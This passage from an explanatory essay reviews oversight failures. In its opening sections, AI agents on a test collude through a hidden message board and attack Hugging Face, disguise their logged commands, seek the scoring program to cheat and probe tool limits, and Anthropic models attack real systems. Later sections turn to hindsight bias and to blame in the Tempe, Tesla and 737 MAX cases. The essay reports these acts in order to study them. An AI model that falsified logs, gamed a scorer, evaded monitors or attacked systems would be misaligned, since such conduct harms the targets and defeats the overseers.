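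### What reviewers could recover from the logs

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. They conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

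They worked from 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The remaining gaps affect what a reviewer can say about when a failure began. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which Wijk and colleagues reconstructed later. A transcript shows the order of one agent's actions, but a reviewer needs the reconstructed times to tell whether that agent acted before or after another.

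Some log entries were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had disguised actions so that the log showed one command while the system ran another. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests but couldn't rule out better-hidden examples. These agents could change part of the evidence about themselves, which a driver who takes over a car normally can't do with the record of the takeover.

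The reviewers had so much material that they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that some of its errors went unnoticed for a while. The best methods tested on Who&When find the exact failing step in only about half of the logs, which are much shorter than those from the incident.

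The review's broad account of events is fairly reliable, because reviewers can check one agent's messages against the transcripts of others. The details of any single agent's conduct are less certain. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the review can't establish whether the failure began there. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of such an incident, including its root causes, to take weeks or months.

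### Reading a motive from written reasoning

Agents' logs, unlike vehicle logs, contain written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. Many had an impossible version of the task and were looking for ways to cheat.

The reviewers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

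| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Based on what the agents wrote, the model judged that the scoring program was the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

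The agents' behaviour gives the account some independent support. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes, so stealing answers would have gained them little. They kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes, but OpenAI's version did not. A reviewer could find this expectation in the transcripts but could learn only from OpenAI that it was wrong.

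Anthropic's experience gives a stronger reason for caution. In July, it said its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the internet was a simulation, clearer signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. With those signs, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the model's conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness.

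The changes had a different effect on Claude Opus 4.7. The model identified the target as a real company in its reasoning but assumed that the attack was authorised. When Anthropic added clues that the attack wasn't authorised, the model went ahead with it much less often, so the stated assumption does seem to have influenced its behaviour in this case.

The reruns also showed that one apparently good decision was unusual. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points, most runs continued the attack. The original log was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from a single log how often the model would stop.

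### Judging a log when the ending is known

Reviewers of a failed run usually know how it ended, which makes earlier warning signs look clearer than they were. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes, and asked how likely each had been. One group wasn't told the outcome, and each of the other groups read that a different one of the four had happened.

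In Fischhoff's first experiment, people who didn't know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. People who were told a false outcome also rated that outcome as more likely, so the effect didn't come from knowing the history. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have foreseen.

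Outcomes also influence how people rate a decision, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), a set of five studies with students. In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision higher on a seven-point scale when the patient lived than when he died, although the risk was the same. Students who were asked whether outcomes should count generally said no.

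Both biases could affect a review of the advice OpenAI's staff gave on June 27. Anyone who reads it after the break-in knows that agents from the same kind of test went on to attack another company. Suppose the staff had seen 50 similar alerts and only this one came before a serious incident. Stopping the test after every alert would have interrupted 49 harmless runs. A fair review should include those 49 runs, but an investigator who works backwards from the break-in sees only the alert that came before it.

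These experiments used short written cases, so they can't show how large the effect is when people review an agent's log. The Who&When labels can't show it either, because all the annotators knew that the runs had failed.

Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that telling reviewers to ignore how a run ended isn't enough. Hiding the outcome should work better. Reviewers could read logs from a mix of failed and successful runs, one step at a time, and say at each step whether they would stop the agent. If most reviewers would have let a step pass, the failure may still have begun there, but a live supervisor couldn't reasonably have been expected to catch it at that point.

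Anthropic tried something similar with a model as the reviewer. It showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the Mythos 5 run, without the steps that came before. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from real systems. The bias here came from the run's earlier reasoning rather than its ending, but the remedy was again to separate the evidence from what might mislead the reviewer.

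### When a late finding becomes a training label

If a reviewer finds a failure months late, the controller may already have learned from it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. Agents in that run increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI identified the pattern only in a review after the incident.

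Correcting the label in August doesn't remove what the model learned in May. A developer has to train against the behaviour or go back to an earlier version of the model. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of this model and the models derived from it.

Outcome bias can also produce the wrong labels. Suppose that agents probe outside their permitted limits in 100 runs, and five of those runs end in a break-in. Reviewers investigate the five and change their reward from 1 to −1, but the other 95 keep their reward of 1. The average reward for probing is then

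(95 × 1 + 5 × (−1)) / 100 = 0.9

Training would still encourage the agents to probe. The penalty for a break-in would have to be larger than 19 to make the average negative if the other 95 runs stayed the same. Labelling the probing itself as bad in all 100 runs would solve the problem without such a large penalty.

The label also has to cover the right actions. If OpenAI's engineers penalised only the actions from July 11 onwards, the model might learn not to break into other companies but still set up secret message boards. If they penalised every message between agents, they would also discourage the legitimate cooperation that OpenAI trains some agents for. An overlong window of 30 robot actions causes the same problem, but here the window would cover weeks of activity.

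Mistaking a model's motive would lead to a different kind of error, an inadequate remedy. Under Anthropic's July explanation, the obvious remedy was to tell the models clearly which systems were real and which they could attack. Its September findings suggest that Mythos 5 also needed training against recklessness and biased reasoning.

When an automated reviewer misses a failure, the error can carry over into training. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. If a developer used such a monitor to label training data, it would label the run acceptable, and the next model would learn to repeat that reasoning.

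## Whether a late correction makes the supervisor at fault

A supervisor who corrects a controller late may have done nothing wrong. In the version of the robot example where the robot hits a post at step 63, the drift became visible at step 46, and steering back would have prevented the collision only up to step 50. The supervisor took over at step 60, one second too late. But even a perfectly attentive supervisor would have had only 0.4 seconds to see the drift, decide and act, which is too short for anyone.

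The time that matters for fault is therefore different from the oversight latency:

time available = last moment when a correction would work − first moment when an attentive supervisor could see the failure

If the post had stood further along the path, so that steering back worked until step 76, the supervisor would have had 3 seconds. A takeover at step 80 would then need an explanation. People disagree about which explanations should count, especially when the supervisor had stopped watching.

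### The duty to watch

One view is that anyone who agrees to supervise a system is responsible for failing to act. Carmakers write this into their terms of use. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) note in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* that manufacturers make the driver of a partly automated car legally responsible by requiring them to stay vigilant and ready to take over at any time.

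People who hold this view can point out that others depend on the supervisor. A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with an unreliable controller, and the arrangement is acceptable partly because someone has promised to watch the controller. Holding supervisors responsible also gives them a reason to keep watching.

Being unable to react in time also doesn't excuse a supervisor who caused that inability. A lifeguard who is reading a novel can't save a swimmer who goes under unseen, but we blame the lifeguard for reading. On this view, a supervisor breaches their duty by looking away, even if the controller hasn't failed yet, and the later failure only determines whether anyone gets hurt.

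### The moral crumple zone

The opposing view puts the fault on whoever designed a job that people can't do reliably. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the best-known statement of this view, and it studies several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system malfunctions, even if that person had little control over what it did. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises it, this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". It can happen by accident or intentionally.

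Elish criticizes the reassurance that comes from keeping a "human in the loop". The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a summary of her talk, describes the common belief that human judgment will always be able to overrule the machine. In practice, control is spread over several people and systems, which makes it much harder to tell who should answer for the result.

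Research on driving supports the claim that supervising automation is hard. According to Beckers and colleagues, people who do it for a long time lose track of what is happening around them, and their minds wander because the work is monotonous. They need time to catch up, and they may not have it when a failure is sudden.

However, the human nearest to a failure may deserve the blame. Anyone applying Elish's idea to a particular accident has to establish whether an attentive supervisor could have responded in the time available, and whether an ordinary person could have stayed attentive for that long. A designer can fail on either count. For example, three seconds' warning may be enough for an attentive person but too little for someone who has been monitoring the system for eight uneventful hours.

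### Blame when the driver and the car both make a mistake

Experiments can show whether people shift blame towards the human, though not who deserves it. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who watched and could override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

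In the crashes that resemble a late or missing correction, the main driver stayed on a course that would hit the pedestrian and the second driver didn't intervene. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on scales of 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give the averages for the first study, which had 786 participants:

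| Main driver | Second driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |

The first row is the ordinary case of a person supervising a self-driving car. The machine stayed on course to hit the pedestrian and the human failed to stop it, yet the human got 16 points more blame than the machine. The machine acted exactly as the main driver did in the third row, but it got 11 points less blame because its supervisor was a person.

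A second study compared these cars with ones that had a single driver. A machine driving alone scored 76, and a machine with a human supervisor scored 60. The human supervisor scored 70, compared with 76 for a person driving an ordinary car. Participants therefore treated failing to correct a machine as nearly as bad as driving into the pedestrian. This is close to the effect Elish describes.

People blamed the machine less only when a human had also made a mistake. In other versions of the crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. The second driver then received a blame rating of 87 if human and 84 if a machine.

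The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Across Awad and Levine's five studies, participants blamed the human more than the machine by about 17, 17, 4, 11 and 3 points. The 4-point gap came from dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one person or five, where it's less clear what counts as a mistake. The 3-point gap came from the largest study, which had 2,000 participants. A lawyer or regulator who expected a 17-point bias in every case would be overconfident.

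Having the last chance to act made little difference to how much blame a driver received. In four of the five studies, the second driver's blame was within 2 points of the main driver's after the researchers controlled for which driver was human. In the fifth, it was about 7 points lower. Someone who thinks fault belongs to whoever had the last chance to stop the harm would have expected the second driver to receive clearly more blame.

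### Blame when the driver could hardly have acted

Beckers and colleagues asked more directly whether people take a driver's ability into account. They gave each of 250 participants one of five short stories. In every story, a car drove itself without trouble for a long time, then met a situation it couldn't handle and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to take over, and the car crashed.

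In one story, the driver was paying full attention. In the others, the driver was distracted for a short or a long time, either by choice, such as looking for a podcast, or because their mind had wandered to dinner or holiday plans. Participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to take control, then the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer, all on 100-point scales.

Participants put most of the blame on the driver in every story. In the researchers' model, blame was about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness and thought them less able to take control. Yet they did not blame drivers less when they saw them as less able, or shift any blame to the car or the manufacturer.

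Distracted drivers got about 10 points more blame than the attentive one, although the estimate is imprecise enough that the true difference could be close to zero. Blame did not differ significantly between drivers who had chosen their distraction and those who hadn't. This pattern is harder to defend, because the lifeguard argument applies to someone who decides to read the news at the wheel but not to someone who daydreams, since people don't decide to daydream.

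The length of the distraction also made no significant difference. That comparison is weak because in the story about a long daydream, as printed in the paper, the driver is inattentive for only "a few seconds".

The paper's title goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The stories don't establish that the crash was unavoidable, and a participant could reasonably have thought that the attentive driver should have avoided it. The results do show that participants who doubted the driver's ability to respond didn't blame the driver correspondingly less.

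Neither group varied how many seconds the driver had, so their experiments can't show whether blame depends on the time available. Beckers and colleagues' finding on perceived ability suggests that it does so only weakly, if at all. However, they cite studies in which people shifted blame to the car or its maker when the driver had no steering wheel, pedals or other way to override the car. People may therefore treat ability as all or nothing, and assume that a driver who has a brake pedal is able to use it. To test this, researchers could describe the same crash with one, three and ten seconds between the first visible danger and the impact.

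### Tempe, second by second

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, is the best-documented case of a supervisor who acted too late. A Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system built by Uber hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

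| Time before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drove at 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Still looking down |
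| 1.5 s | Saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognised that a collision was imminent and held back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back | Looked up |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

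The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Two faults in the system explain most of the middle rows. Its engineers hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object.

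Uber built in the one-second pause at the end because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but nothing signaled to the operator that it had begun. If the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits after the pause, it didn't brake hard even to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the system alerted her to this one only 0.2 seconds before the crash.

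The latency depends on which event it is measured from. It was about 5.6 seconds from the first misclassification, 1.2 seconds from when the system recognised the emergency, and 0.2 seconds from the alert. Recording the failure at the time of the takeover would place it 0.02 seconds before impact.

NTSB separately worked out what an attentive operator could have done, which these figures don't show. The car was leaving a bend when it first detected the pedestrian, and drivers in a bend don't usually look that far outside their lane. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian would have been in an attentive driver's normal view. NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. Overall, it estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

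That estimate looks cautious. At the deceleration police measured at the site, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. Ignoring the brief time brakes take to reach full force, the operator could have braked later than NTSB assumed and still stopped. She looked up with about a second left, so even this later deadline had passed by the time she could react.

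Given measured takeover times, 2 to 4 seconds would have been enough for many attentive drivers but not all. The NTSB concluded that the operator could "likely" have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

### Who answered for the Tempe crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She had been streaming a television show, although Uber prohibited phone use. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds straight. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

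This case supports the duty view about as well as a real case can. The operator looked down about 0.4 seconds before the system first detected the pedestrian, so she had stopped watching before the failure began.

The NTSB also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it usually works. The NTSB described research in which people were worse at detecting failures when failures were rare, and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

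Uber had made the operator's job harder. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. It also switched off Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's own system was driving, because the two could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In the simulations, its braking system avoided her in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed ideal sensors.

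The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed "complacency" to both Uber and the operator. He wrote that Uber had removed the second person because everything was going so well. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a factor, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

When the NTSB determines a probable cause, it doesn't assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Awad and Levine note that a county prosecutor's investigation cleared Uber of criminal charges. But prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

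Elish's idea fits this outcome in one respect, because the only person to face criminal punishment was the one nearest to the crash. But she had a real chance to prevent the death and gave it up to watch television, so she was not merely a crumple zone. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury had to decide how much Uber's choices reduced her responsibility.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury had to divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil case in federal court in Miami. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

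Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He was speeding, he wasn't looking at the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way.

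On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said it would appeal, so a higher court could still change the result.

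Awad and Levine warned that juries might blame manufacturers too little when the driver and the car both fail. This jury blamed the driver more than the company, as their experiments predict, but at a ratio of two to one, the company still received a substantial share. Converting their first study's ratings for a machine driver and a human supervisor into shares gives the machine 44% (57 out of 130). The comparison is rough because those participants read a few lines about a car that simply failed, while the jurors heard that McGee was pressing the accelerator. One verdict also can't show how juries behave in general.

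The verdict shows that a court can apply both the duty view and the design view. McGee's failure to watch didn't relieve Tesla of responsibility for a product that the jury believed made such a failure more dangerous.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were watching, unlike the supervisors in Tempe and Key Largo, but they still couldn't correct the controller in time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

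The controller in both cases was MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. On the Lion Air flight, the crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise a mistaken MCAS activation, pull the nose back up and, if necessary, switch off the motor that was moving the tail. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result "catastrophic".

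The NTSB examined the assumption in a separate report in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS movement, but it hadn't simulated the sensor failure that could cause one. In the accidents, that failure also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which of several alarms mattered while MCAS pushed the nose down. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately accounted for how these alerts would affect pilots' responses.

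Indonesia's accident investigators reached a similar conclusion about Lion Air, finding that the assumptions about pilots had followed the industry's guidelines but were still wrong. This partly defends Boeing's engineers, but it makes the problem larger, because other designers could follow the same guidelines and make the same mistake. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew were supervising a controller they didn't know existed.

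The response time assumed in a safety assessment is a claim about people, and engineers can test it as they would a claim about a sensor. If the assessment allows four seconds and half of pilots need ten, the design has no safeguard in half of the cases, even if the manual clearly makes correction the pilot's duty. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing made the pilots' job easier by changing MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each event. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, which prepared them better for that job.

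### Cause, chance and duty

These cases are hard to judge partly because "fault" covers three different things: causing the failure, having a chance to prevent the harm, and having a duty to use that chance. They can belong to different parties, and each party's chance comes at a different time:

| Case | What caused the failure | Who had a chance to prevent the harm | Who had a duty to do so |
|---|---|---|---|
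| Robot and post | The robot's controller | Its designers, before the run; the supervisor had only 0.4 s | The supervisor, during the run; the designers, before it |
| Tempe | Uber's system misread the pedestrian | Uber, for months; the operator, for 2 to 4 s if she had been watching | Uber, in planning the tests; the operator, throughout the drive |
| Key Largo | The car's design and the driver's actions, according to the jury | Tesla, in deciding where Autopilot would work; the driver, until he could no longer stop | Tesla and the driver |
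| 737 MAX | MCAS acted on a false reading | Boeing, during design; the pilots, for a short time and amid other alarms | Boeing and the regulator, before the flights; the pilots, during them |

On the duty view, the operator in Tempe was at fault if she had a duty to correct the system and a usable chance to do so, even though she didn't cause it to misread the pedestrian. The 737 MAX pilots had the same kind of duty, but their chance was much poorer than Boeing had assumed. Judging both cases by the length of the delay would miss this difference.

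Designers can usually act to prevent a failure long before the supervisor can, and they have more time to do it. Uber could have kept the second operator or reviewed its recordings on any day in the five months before the crash. Those opportunities don't reduce the operator's duty to the pedestrian during the last six seconds. Two parties can each be fully capable of preventing the same death, so dividing fault into shares that add up to 100%, as the jury in Miami had to, is more a way to divide damages than a description of what happened.

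The distinction also applies to people who approve an AI agent's actions one by one. In the earlier example, the person who approved the wrong decision at step 7 had a duty to check it but may have had no real chance of spotting the mistake. An investigator would have to find out what the person could see, how long they had to look at it, and how many harmless requests they had already approved that day.
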